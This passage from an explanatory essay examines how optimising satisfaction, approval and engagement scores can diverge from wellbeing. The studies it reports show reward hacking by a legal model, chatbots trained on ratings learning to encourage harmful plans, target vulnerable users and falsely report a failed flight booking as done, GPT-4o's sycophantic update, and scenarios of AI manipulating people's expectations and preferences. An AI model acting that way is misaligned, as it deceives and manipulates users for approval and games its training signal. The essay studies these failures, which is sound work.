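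Random errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain the fall, because they only slow the gains. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to extreme values. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall with other training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline when models are trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested models trained to satisfy written grading criteria. In a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

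The curve does not always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work in which the true score kept improving, fell from the start, or fell and then recovered. It also gives an example of a harmless error, in which a proxy overstates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. The harmful errors are those that favour particular actions.

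None of these experiments measured happiness. Gao and colleagues also note that their set-up leaves out any gap between people's ratings and what they really want. Chatbots trained on user feedback do have that gap, and so would a system trained on ratings to improve wellbeing.

### Patients, students and citizens

Institutions were using satisfaction scores as targets long before AI systems did. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a US government programme that pays hospitals more for higher scores on patient surveys. The worry is that doctors will please patients at the expense of their health, for instance by ordering unnecessary scans.

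*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of 51,946 American adults to examine how patients' satisfaction related to their later health. Patients rated how well their doctors listened and explained things, and how good their care was overall. The most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher medical spending the following year than the least satisfied quarter. Among the 36,428 people followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%. The comparison allowed for age, income, illness and earlier use of health care.

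This evidence is correlational. Very ill patients may get more attention from their doctors, rate them more highly for it and also be more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding people who had both poor health and several chronic diseases, and the gap in mortality grew to 44%. That counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but a survey can miss serious illness. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) also suggested that the result might be spurious.

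Later work casts doubt on the idea that unnecessary care leads to good ratings. In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,743 primary care professionals into ten groups by how much care of little medical value their patients received. The ratings came from an almost entirely separate sample of patients, so a link could not arise merely because the people who seek more care also admire their doctors. No two groups' ratings differed by more than 0.06 points out of 10, except on waiting times, where patients of the professionals with the most unnecessary care gave lower ratings. This study is also correlational, since patients partly choose their doctors, and it did not measure deaths.

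RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) reports that dozens of studies found either a positive link or no link between patients' ratings and the quality of their treatment. Satisfaction therefore seems to be a weak proxy for good care, but there is little reason to think that higher ratings usually mean worse care. However, these studies mostly compare ratings with the care patients received. They don't test what doctors do when their income depends on the ratings. Fenton and colleagues cite a more relevant finding, that doctors whose pay was more strongly tied to satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for acute back pain.

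The evidence on teaching is stronger because it comes from universities that assigned students to professors at random. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West studied the US Air Force Academy, where students take the same exams whichever professor they have. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse on average in later, related courses. A university that promoted its highest-rated professors could therefore end up with students who learn less. At Bocconi University in Italy, Michela Braga and colleagues found in 2014 that professors who improved students' later grades got worse ratings.

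Random assignment shows that the professors affected later grades, but not that wanting good ratings made any of them teach badly, because how much the ratings mattered to each professor was not randomly assigned. Similarly, the accountant's assistant could make a suggestion that scores well this week but leaves her worse off next year.

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer applied the same concern to whole countries in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007). They argue that happiness surveys are informative partly because little depends on the answers. If governments tried to maximise a national score, politicians would have a reason to manipulate it, and citizens would have a reason to misreport how they felt. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to inform public debate and improve political institutions. Their argument is based on incentives, and no country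 has tested it by making a happiness score its only goal. Governments have similar reasons to manipulate unemployment figures, and many countries limit the risk by having independent statisticians produce them.

### Who does the gaming

Noise and extreme values can ruin a target even without gaming. Gaming may come from the machine, its operator or the person answering, and each needs a different remedy.

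A machine can exploit a measure without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a flawed proxy. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. An assistant trained on mood scores could similarly learn to ask users about their mood just after a joke. Better training data may help here, because the fault is in what the score rewards.

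Operators can manipulate a score even if the machine works perfectly. Suppose 80 of an app's users rate their lives at 7 and 20 rate them at 3, for an average of 6.2. If the 20 unhappy users delete the app and the company surveys only those who remain, the average rises to 7 although nobody is happier. The company could also raise the score by surveying people just after a holiday or by dropping questions about loneliness. An outside body that chose the sample and the questions could prevent this, but retraining the model would not.

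People may have their own reasons to misreport their happiness. The accountant might report a 9 because she fears her employer will see her answers, or a 3 because unhappy teams get extra staff. In a team of ten, lowering her answer from 7 to 3 would reduce the average by 0.4 points, enough to affect a budget. In a national survey of 10,000 people, the same change would reduce it by 0.0004. People therefore have more reason to exaggerate in a workplace survey than in a national one, unless a union or a political party persuades many of them to do it together. Keeping answers confidential would remove her reason to report a 9 but not her reason to report a 3, because the extra staff would still depend on the team's average.

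## Approval and engagement as substitutes for wellbeing

Consumer AI systems learn from engagement, meaning how much people use them, and from approval, meaning the ratings people give to particular replies or posts, but rarely from happiness questionnaires. Engagement and approval are easy to collect. A thumbs-up reaches the company within seconds, whereas a measure of a user's life satisfaction a year from now will arrive after the company has replaced the model that advised them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons for the interest in users' ratings: they are free, suit a company's commercial interests, and let it adapt replies to each person's taste.

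In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is one possible reason, but the accountant's visit tonight would count the same whether she came back because yesterday's advice worked, because it failed and she is still miserable, or because she opens the app whenever she is bored.

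### Preference training, step by step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, describe preference training in similar terms. It usually goes roughly like this:

1. Developers take a model that has learned from a huge amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer.
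3. The developers train a reward model to predict those choices.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.
5. The company gives the new version to a small share of its users and compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. This is called an A/B test.

The second step introduces the short-term bias. Suppose the accountant wants help replying to a curt email from her manager. One answer is reassurance that her anger is justified, with a draft of a sharp reply. The other is a suggestion to wait until morning and ask him what he meant. A rater who reads both for a minute may well find the first more satisfying. Three weeks later, the sharp reply may keep her from getting the transfer she wanted, but nobody goes back to correct the rating.

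The reward model spreads the error by applying what it learned from this choice to other people with angry emails, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to take their side. The A/B test misses the problem it should catch because its users also give their ratings within minutes, so they have the same bias as the original raters.

Companies no longer train models on human ratings alone. They also reward correct and safe answers and use training examples based on written principles. How much the bias matters therefore depends on how much weight companies give to ratings.

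### How use can rise while benefit falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of someone scrolling through videos or posts with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, assuming that people want whatever they consume, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

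The person in the model has two sets of preferences. Her reflective preferences concern what is worth her time, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat these as her real ones. Her impulsive preferences respond only to the item in front of her. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side, as long as she still wants more.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time.
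- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item is so tempting that she moves on to the next one without thinking.

Her average benefit from a visit, and the average number of items she views, are then

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

use = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the content is still worth watching. The second covers the items she watches after she has had enough, each of which leaves her worse off by W. The table uses invented values of v = 2 and W = 1.

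| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

In the last two rows, she watches the same number of items but benefits by very different amounts. A company that records only how long she stays cannot tell the two cases apart. If it keeps making the content more tempting, her use rises until p reaches about 0.91, where her benefit is zero. Beyond that point visits do her more harm than good, so she stops coming and her use drops from 20 items to none. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

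The company in this model wants to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats use as evidence of what they want. A charity that reordered the posts a user sees according to her past behaviour would make the same mistake. However, if more tempting content is also more valuable to her, use and benefit can rise together at first and diverge only later.

The model shows that use and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the user can predict how much a typical visit will benefit her, which is optimistic because people often misjudge their future feelings. Experiments are needed to find out whether real platforms leave people worse off.

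### Facebook's ranking change and the deactivation experiments

Facebook moved away from plain engagement and toward "meaningful" interactions, which it hoped would improve wellbeing. According to Partnership on AI, the company asked a panel of thousands of people what they had found most meaningful, on Facebook or elsewhere. It then used the answers to train a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions.

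Facebook accepted some loss of engagement to promote meaningful interactions. It estimated that related changes to its video product cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in late 2017. But its new ranking had to predict meaningful interactions from behaviour such as commenting, and posts that make people angry also get many comments. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook staff warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage.

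Experiments in which people give up social media measure its overall effect more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people who quit were no less happy, and some seemed happier. In two much larger experiments, published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The comparison groups deactivated for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook for all six weeks and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram.

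These effects are small. On a bell curve, an improvement of 0.06 SD puts about 52% of people above the comparison group's average. By the planning formula used earlier, a study would need about 4,400 people per group to detect an effect of that size, and about 9,300 to detect the Instagram result, so smaller studies could easily have missed both. The weeks before a bitter election may have been an unusually good time to be offline. Still, people had been spending a good deal of time on services that, on average, made them feel slightly worse. Some had other reasons to use them, such as following the news or keeping up with relatives on Facebook.

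### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

A social media company mostly chooses among posts that other people wrote. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training can adapt them much more closely to whatever earns a good rating.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Some of these users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training. In another test, the chatbot tried to book a flight but got an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

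In the drug and similar conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others sensible advice. A company could easily miss this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve of the chatbot's replies 80% of the time, and the other 20, who are susceptible, approve 50% of the time. If the chatbot starts encouraging those 20 and they always approve, overall approval rises from 79.4% to 80.4%, which looks like a modest improvement.

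Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but barely changed the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left the chatbot with subtler forms of manipulation.

The set-up of the 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues made the result more likely. They designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour, and the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users give less obvious clues. The experiment showed what training on ratings can produce, but it could not show whether real people rate harmful replies highly.

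On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The GPT-4o update passed most of OpenAI's checks, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day. Some staff who tested it by hand thought it felt wrong, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

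After the release, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery, although the A/B test had suggested that users liked it. Those who complained may have differed from the people in the test. People may also enjoy a compliment but dislike a product that constantly flatters them, and ratings of single replies would not show this.

Engagement remained important to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which the company released in August 2025, was less validating and that experts considered it safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

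OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Many of them might have been ill anyway. But if a change in the model made things worse for a group this small, the average rating would hardly move.

### What people approve of

People rate flattery highly, even when it distorts their view of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, someone had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were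 unemployed, and the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. According to Stanford, people judged the two kinds of chatbot equally objective, so they could not easily have corrected for the flattery.

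Without a neutral chatbot in the comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they apologised or whether their wellbeing changed. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. The accountant, for example, probably does not owe her bullying manager an apology. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which users of a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social contacts, is better evidence of lasting harm.

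Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for ones that might disempower the user, for example by confirming a false belief, judging the user's partner, or making personal decisions for the user. Each severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

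To measure approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. One group of users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". When users had come to believe something false, ratings were still above average. Approval seems to fall only when people notice the harm, and a false belief is hard for the person who holds it to notice.

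This evidence is correlational. People choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and a better answer might have earned an even higher rating. A language model did the classifying and occasionally made mistakes.

A well-designed reward model may do better than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests that encouraged disempowering replies, then used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best one. Choosing among more answers neither raised nor lowered by much how often the selected answer was disempowering.

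### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

People also prefer warmth when they rate a model after one session. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for long enough to see whether that preference lasted. They adjusted the internal activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions with different levels of warmth. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if it were building a friendship.

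They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warmer, relationship-seeking versions with the colder ones. Ratings are out of 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful | No clear difference |
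| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher on average, but shrinking over the month |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
| Loneliness and social connection | No clear difference |

The gap in engagement narrowed as people slowly tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. A company that relied on a single session would have greatly overestimated how much its users would prefer the warm version a month later.

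For emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the data are consistent with a difference of no more than about 0.05 SD in either direction, so warmth probably neither helped nor harmed the average person much. Kirk and colleagues cannot show whether daily chats were better than none, because everyone in this trial had them. They ran a second study in which people had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

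Attachment to the chatbot grew while enjoyment of it faded. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the warm versions, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Part of the sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and missing the chatbot does not mean that it harmed them. It is more worrying that 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced about one extra such case for every 23 people who used them.

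People liked a moderately warm version best. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler than that, but across 100 models, warmth had tended to increase since 2023. If companies keep following early ratings, they may settle near the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

### Where approval is a good enough guide

Companies still have good reasons to use approval. The first is that no company could run a wellbeing trial for every small change. A trial that could detect a small effect on wellbeing needs thousands of people and months of waiting, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Without ratings, a company would miss many ordinary faults, since, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

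Relying on approval also respects people's choices. If someone enjoys a warm chatbot and is no worse off for it, a company needs a good reason to give them a colder one. Sharma and colleagues accept that users may have a lasting wish to let someone else decide, and a person who asks for the exact words of a difficult message may be glad to have them. But approval reflects an informed choice only if people know what they are approving. The simulated travellers who believed they had a flight did not know, and neither did the people who thought a flattering chatbot was objective.

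How well approval tracks benefit depends partly on what the company asks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm versions more engaging but not more helpful, and these versions did not improve their health. People rated conversations about personal matters 4 points less helpful than conversations about politics, and those who had the personal conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD). These are only two comparisons, but in both, asking people whether a conversation was helpful gave a better guide to benefit than asking whether it was engaging.

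Use over several months may be a better guide to wellbeing than clicks. Partnership on AI reports that when YouTube began to penalise clickbait, people watched less at first, but engagement recovered within a few months as they looked for more satisfying videos. However, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, heavy users can keep returning for a long time with very little benefit.

How well approval substitutes for wellbeing depends mostly on the task. It works best when the user can check the result soon and bears most of the harm from a mistake.

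| Task | When the user can judge the result | Is approval a good guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a spreadsheet formula | Within minutes | Usually |
| Booking a flight | When the airline confirms it | Yes, if the rating comes after that |
| Advice about a quarrel | After weeks, and only from one side | Often not |
| Company every evening | After months, if at all | Poor guide to lasting wellbeing |

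Even in the first row, the accountant may approve of a formula that gives plausible totals but leaves out a column, until an auditor finds the gap. But she is much more likely to discover that error than to discover that her sister would have given her better advice about the manager. The same assistant may handle all four tasks, and a company that gives every thumbs-up equal weight in training treats approval of advice about a quarrel as if it were as reliable as approval of a spreadsheet.

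## Raising the score by changing the person

Better questions and better training data can bring a score closer to how people really feel. Suppose that work succeeded completely, and the accountant's assistant could measure her happiness without error. Her happiness would still depend on two things:

happiness = f(her circumstances, how she responds to them)

The assistant could raise her score by getting her away from her bullying manager, or by changing her until the bullying no longer bothered her. Designers cannot simply forbid the assistant to change how people respond, because good therapists and teachers do this all the time. But some of these changes raise the score while leaving the person's life no better or making it worse.

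### Direct stimulation

The extreme case is wireheading. The term comes from early writing about electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, and the AI Safety Book notes that people now use it for drugs as well. A perfect electrode would keep a person's affect at 10 out of 10 all day, which no job or friendship does. A system that aimed only to raise affect would therefore rank the electrode above every other option if it could install one. More accurate measurement would not prevent this, because the person really would feel that good.

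Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether a machine would raise its score by changing the person. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would have this recognition built in and be rewarded whenever people were happy.

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who objected that a bliss drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy Hibbard's goal, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. Yudkowsky argued that the machine would seem to work well while it was too weak to replace people with mannequins. He later replaced the mannequins in his example with microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this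 a contradiction, arguing that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two pictures apart is easier than deciding which of them should count as a smile. Suppose the training examples are photographs of smiles, marked positive, and of frowns, cats and boats, marked negative. A rule that counts microscopic smiley faces as smiles fits all of these examples, and so does a rule that excludes them, because no example shows a microscopic smiley face. He added that even a perfect rule would not be enough, because a powerful machine could wire people's real faces into permanent smiles.

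The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar examples in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a machine with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their brains. It might understand that its designers had meant something else, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the designers meant. This answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction, because a machine could act this way without being stupid.

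Today's language models can easily explain why a microscopic smiley face is not a happy person, so that example is less convincing than it was. By 2008 Hibbard had changed the target from happy expressions to people's "long-term life satisfaction", which mannequins do not have. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that a machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. Recognising satisfaction more accurately would not prevent this, because the modified people really would be satisfied.

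A chatbot cannot put electrodes in anyone's brain. It can change what people expect and what they want, and either can raise their happiness.

### Lower expectations

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how expectations affect happiness from one minute to the next. While lying in a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble, with prizes of up to £3. After every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. This equation fit their ratings best:

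happinessₜ = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the choices j up to the present one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person chose to gamble. RPE is the reward prediction error, or surprise, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. The weights w set how much each term matters, and γ reduces the effect of older events. On average γ was 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had 0.61⁵, or 8%, of the effect of a pound just won.

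Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2, but happier if they could have lost £2. Average earnings rose from £20 to about £28.50 over the experiment, but happiness did not clearly change. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones for points. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's register of repeated studies, lists a 2021 replication that mostly confirmed the results.

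It is less certain which kind of surprise best predicts happiness. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* compared several versions of the equation and found that surprise about whether a choice would win predicted happiness better than surprise about the amount. In one condition, surprise about winning accounted for 58% of the variation in happiness, and surprise about the amount accounted for 47%.

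In all of Rutledge and colleagues' experiments, surprises had a larger weight than expectations. The table shows how a £2,000 bonus would affect the accountant's happiness if we ignore the fading and use invented weights of w₂ = 4 and w₃ = 8 points per £1,000.

| | She expected £3,000 | She expected £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| While she waits | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| After the news | 12 + 8 × (2 − 3) = 4 | 4 + 8 × (2 − 1) = 12 |

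She is happier after receiving the same bonus if she expected less. An assistant that asked about her mood only after the news could therefore raise its score by making her pessimistic. She would be less happy beforehand, because looking forward to a large bonus is pleasant. Each £1,000 taken off her expectations lowers her happiness by w₂ points while she waits and raises it by w₃ − w₂ points afterwards. With these weights, the loss and the gain are equal if the two periods are equally long. People wait years to find out how a career or a marriage will turn out, so for the decisions that matter most, low expectations may take away more happiness than they add.

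Rutledge and colleagues give an example of how someone could exploit the equation. An airline whose flight is an hour late first tells passengers that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. If the alternative is no delay, passengers expect to wait three hours on average. If the same weights apply to each hour of delay, the warning lowers their happiness by 12 points. Learning that the delay is only one hour then leaves them 4 points happier than if nothing had gone wrong. Without the warning, the same delay would have lowered their happiness by 8 points. The researchers add that the airline might well suffer other bad consequences.

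Pleasant surprises also cannot last if people learn from experience. When expectations are right on average, good and bad surprises cancel out. A system that relied on surprises would have to keep the accountant's expectations too low. It might tell her that she had little chance of a transfer when her chances were good, and she might then never apply.

The equation describes passing feelings about small prizes, so it may not hold for whole careers. It also does not cover life satisfaction.

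### Getting used to a new life

People also adjust to large changes without anyone managing their expectations. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* recounts how the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded that people adapt quickly, completely and inevitably, each returning to a personal "set point". Later research by Richard Lucas, Ed Diener and others found that happiness is fairly stable but that some events change it for years.

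*Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by Diener and colleagues in which people adapted completely to marriage, but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which losing a spouse, divorce and unemployment led to lasting declines in well-being, while the gains from marriage and childbirth faded. According to *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*, people who lost a spouse took about seven years to recover, and some may never have recovered fully.

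This is a reason for the accountant's assistant to give more weight to keeping her out of unemployment than to finding her new pleasures. Advising her to resign before she has another job risks a loss she may not get used to, in exchange for a gain that may fade.

Adaptation also makes it easy to undercount a loss. Suppose a woman's life satisfaction falls by 2 points when her husband dies and recovers evenly over seven years. She loses ½ × 2 × 7 = 7 WELLBYs. By that measure, a slightly better job that raised her satisfaction by half a point for fourteen years would make up for his death. Few widows would agree, even if the numbers described their feelings correctly, because they cared about their husbands and not only about their own feelings. A system could reduce the measured loss further by speeding up her recovery, perhaps by getting her to think about him less, but she might not want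 that.

### Wanting less

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people come to want only what they can get. Suppose the accountant wants five things from her job and has three of them, so 60% of her wishes are satisfied. If her assistant persuades her to stop wanting the other two, the figure rises to 100%, even though the job hasn't changed.

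People who have lived with poverty or mistreatment for years may learn to want little and to enjoy small comforts, and a survey of their happiness will then understate what they lack. The economist Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against judging lives by happiness or satisfied desires. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the argument with examples of women who had come to accept hunger or abuse as normal. Both proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as living in good health or moving about safely.

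Giving up a wish can still be sensible. A fifty-year-old who no longer hopes to play professional football has probably lost nothing by it. Whether giving up is sensible often depends on whether the wish was really out of reach. The accountant could get a transfer if she applied, so an assistant that convinced her all managers shout would leave her more contented but worse off.

### Whose judgement counts

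Designers of a system that can change people's preferences have to decide which preferences it should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, begin with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

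In their model, a system chooses its actions to maximise

U = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, θ is the person's state of mind (including preferences, beliefs and emotions), and R is how good the person judges the step to be. Ordinary training methods treat R as fixed. If the system's actions can change θ, someone has to choose which θ to use when judging the step.

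Another of their examples concerns Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob scores each showing at −100 before he is converted and at +100 afterwards. If doing nothing scores 0, then judging every step by his preferences at that moment gives a total after n showings of

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

From the third showing on, the total is positive, so a system that plans that far ahead will convert him.

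| Whose preferences count | What the system does to Bob | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | The believer it creates outvotes the man who objected |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he began as one | He cannot legitimately change his mind |

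Following someone's starting preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however unhappy he became.

Current systems resemble these cases. Carroll and colleagues compare maximising clicks in a recommendation system to judging by a person's preferences at each moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers is closer to judging by their final preferences, because the answer may already have changed the rater's mind. Learning someone's preferences once and then optimising for them is closest to judging by their starting preferences.

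Having the system plan less far ahead rules out slow manipulation but can encourage clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes too late for the system to take into account. Carroll and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. This rule protects Bob, but it only allows the system to do nothing in his case. The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be much use.

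Carroll and colleagues' examples are simple and invented, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. We also can't conclude from the scores alone that the influence is bad. The same scores could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and most people would approve of a teacher who persisted. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

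### When the score takes over

A score can also change what someone cares about without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long holiday in Europe with two old friends. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals.

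The philosopher Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. A person is not captured if they aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel healthier, and give up the target if they don't. Capture can be hard to notice in oneself. An academic may still say that she cares about truth but judge each of her papers by its citation count.

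The paper's best evidence concerns American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that students used to compare schools with different missions, which made them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After a magazine began ranking the schools, most students aimed for the highest-ranked one they could get into. Some had a practical reason, because employers also look at rankings, but many seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

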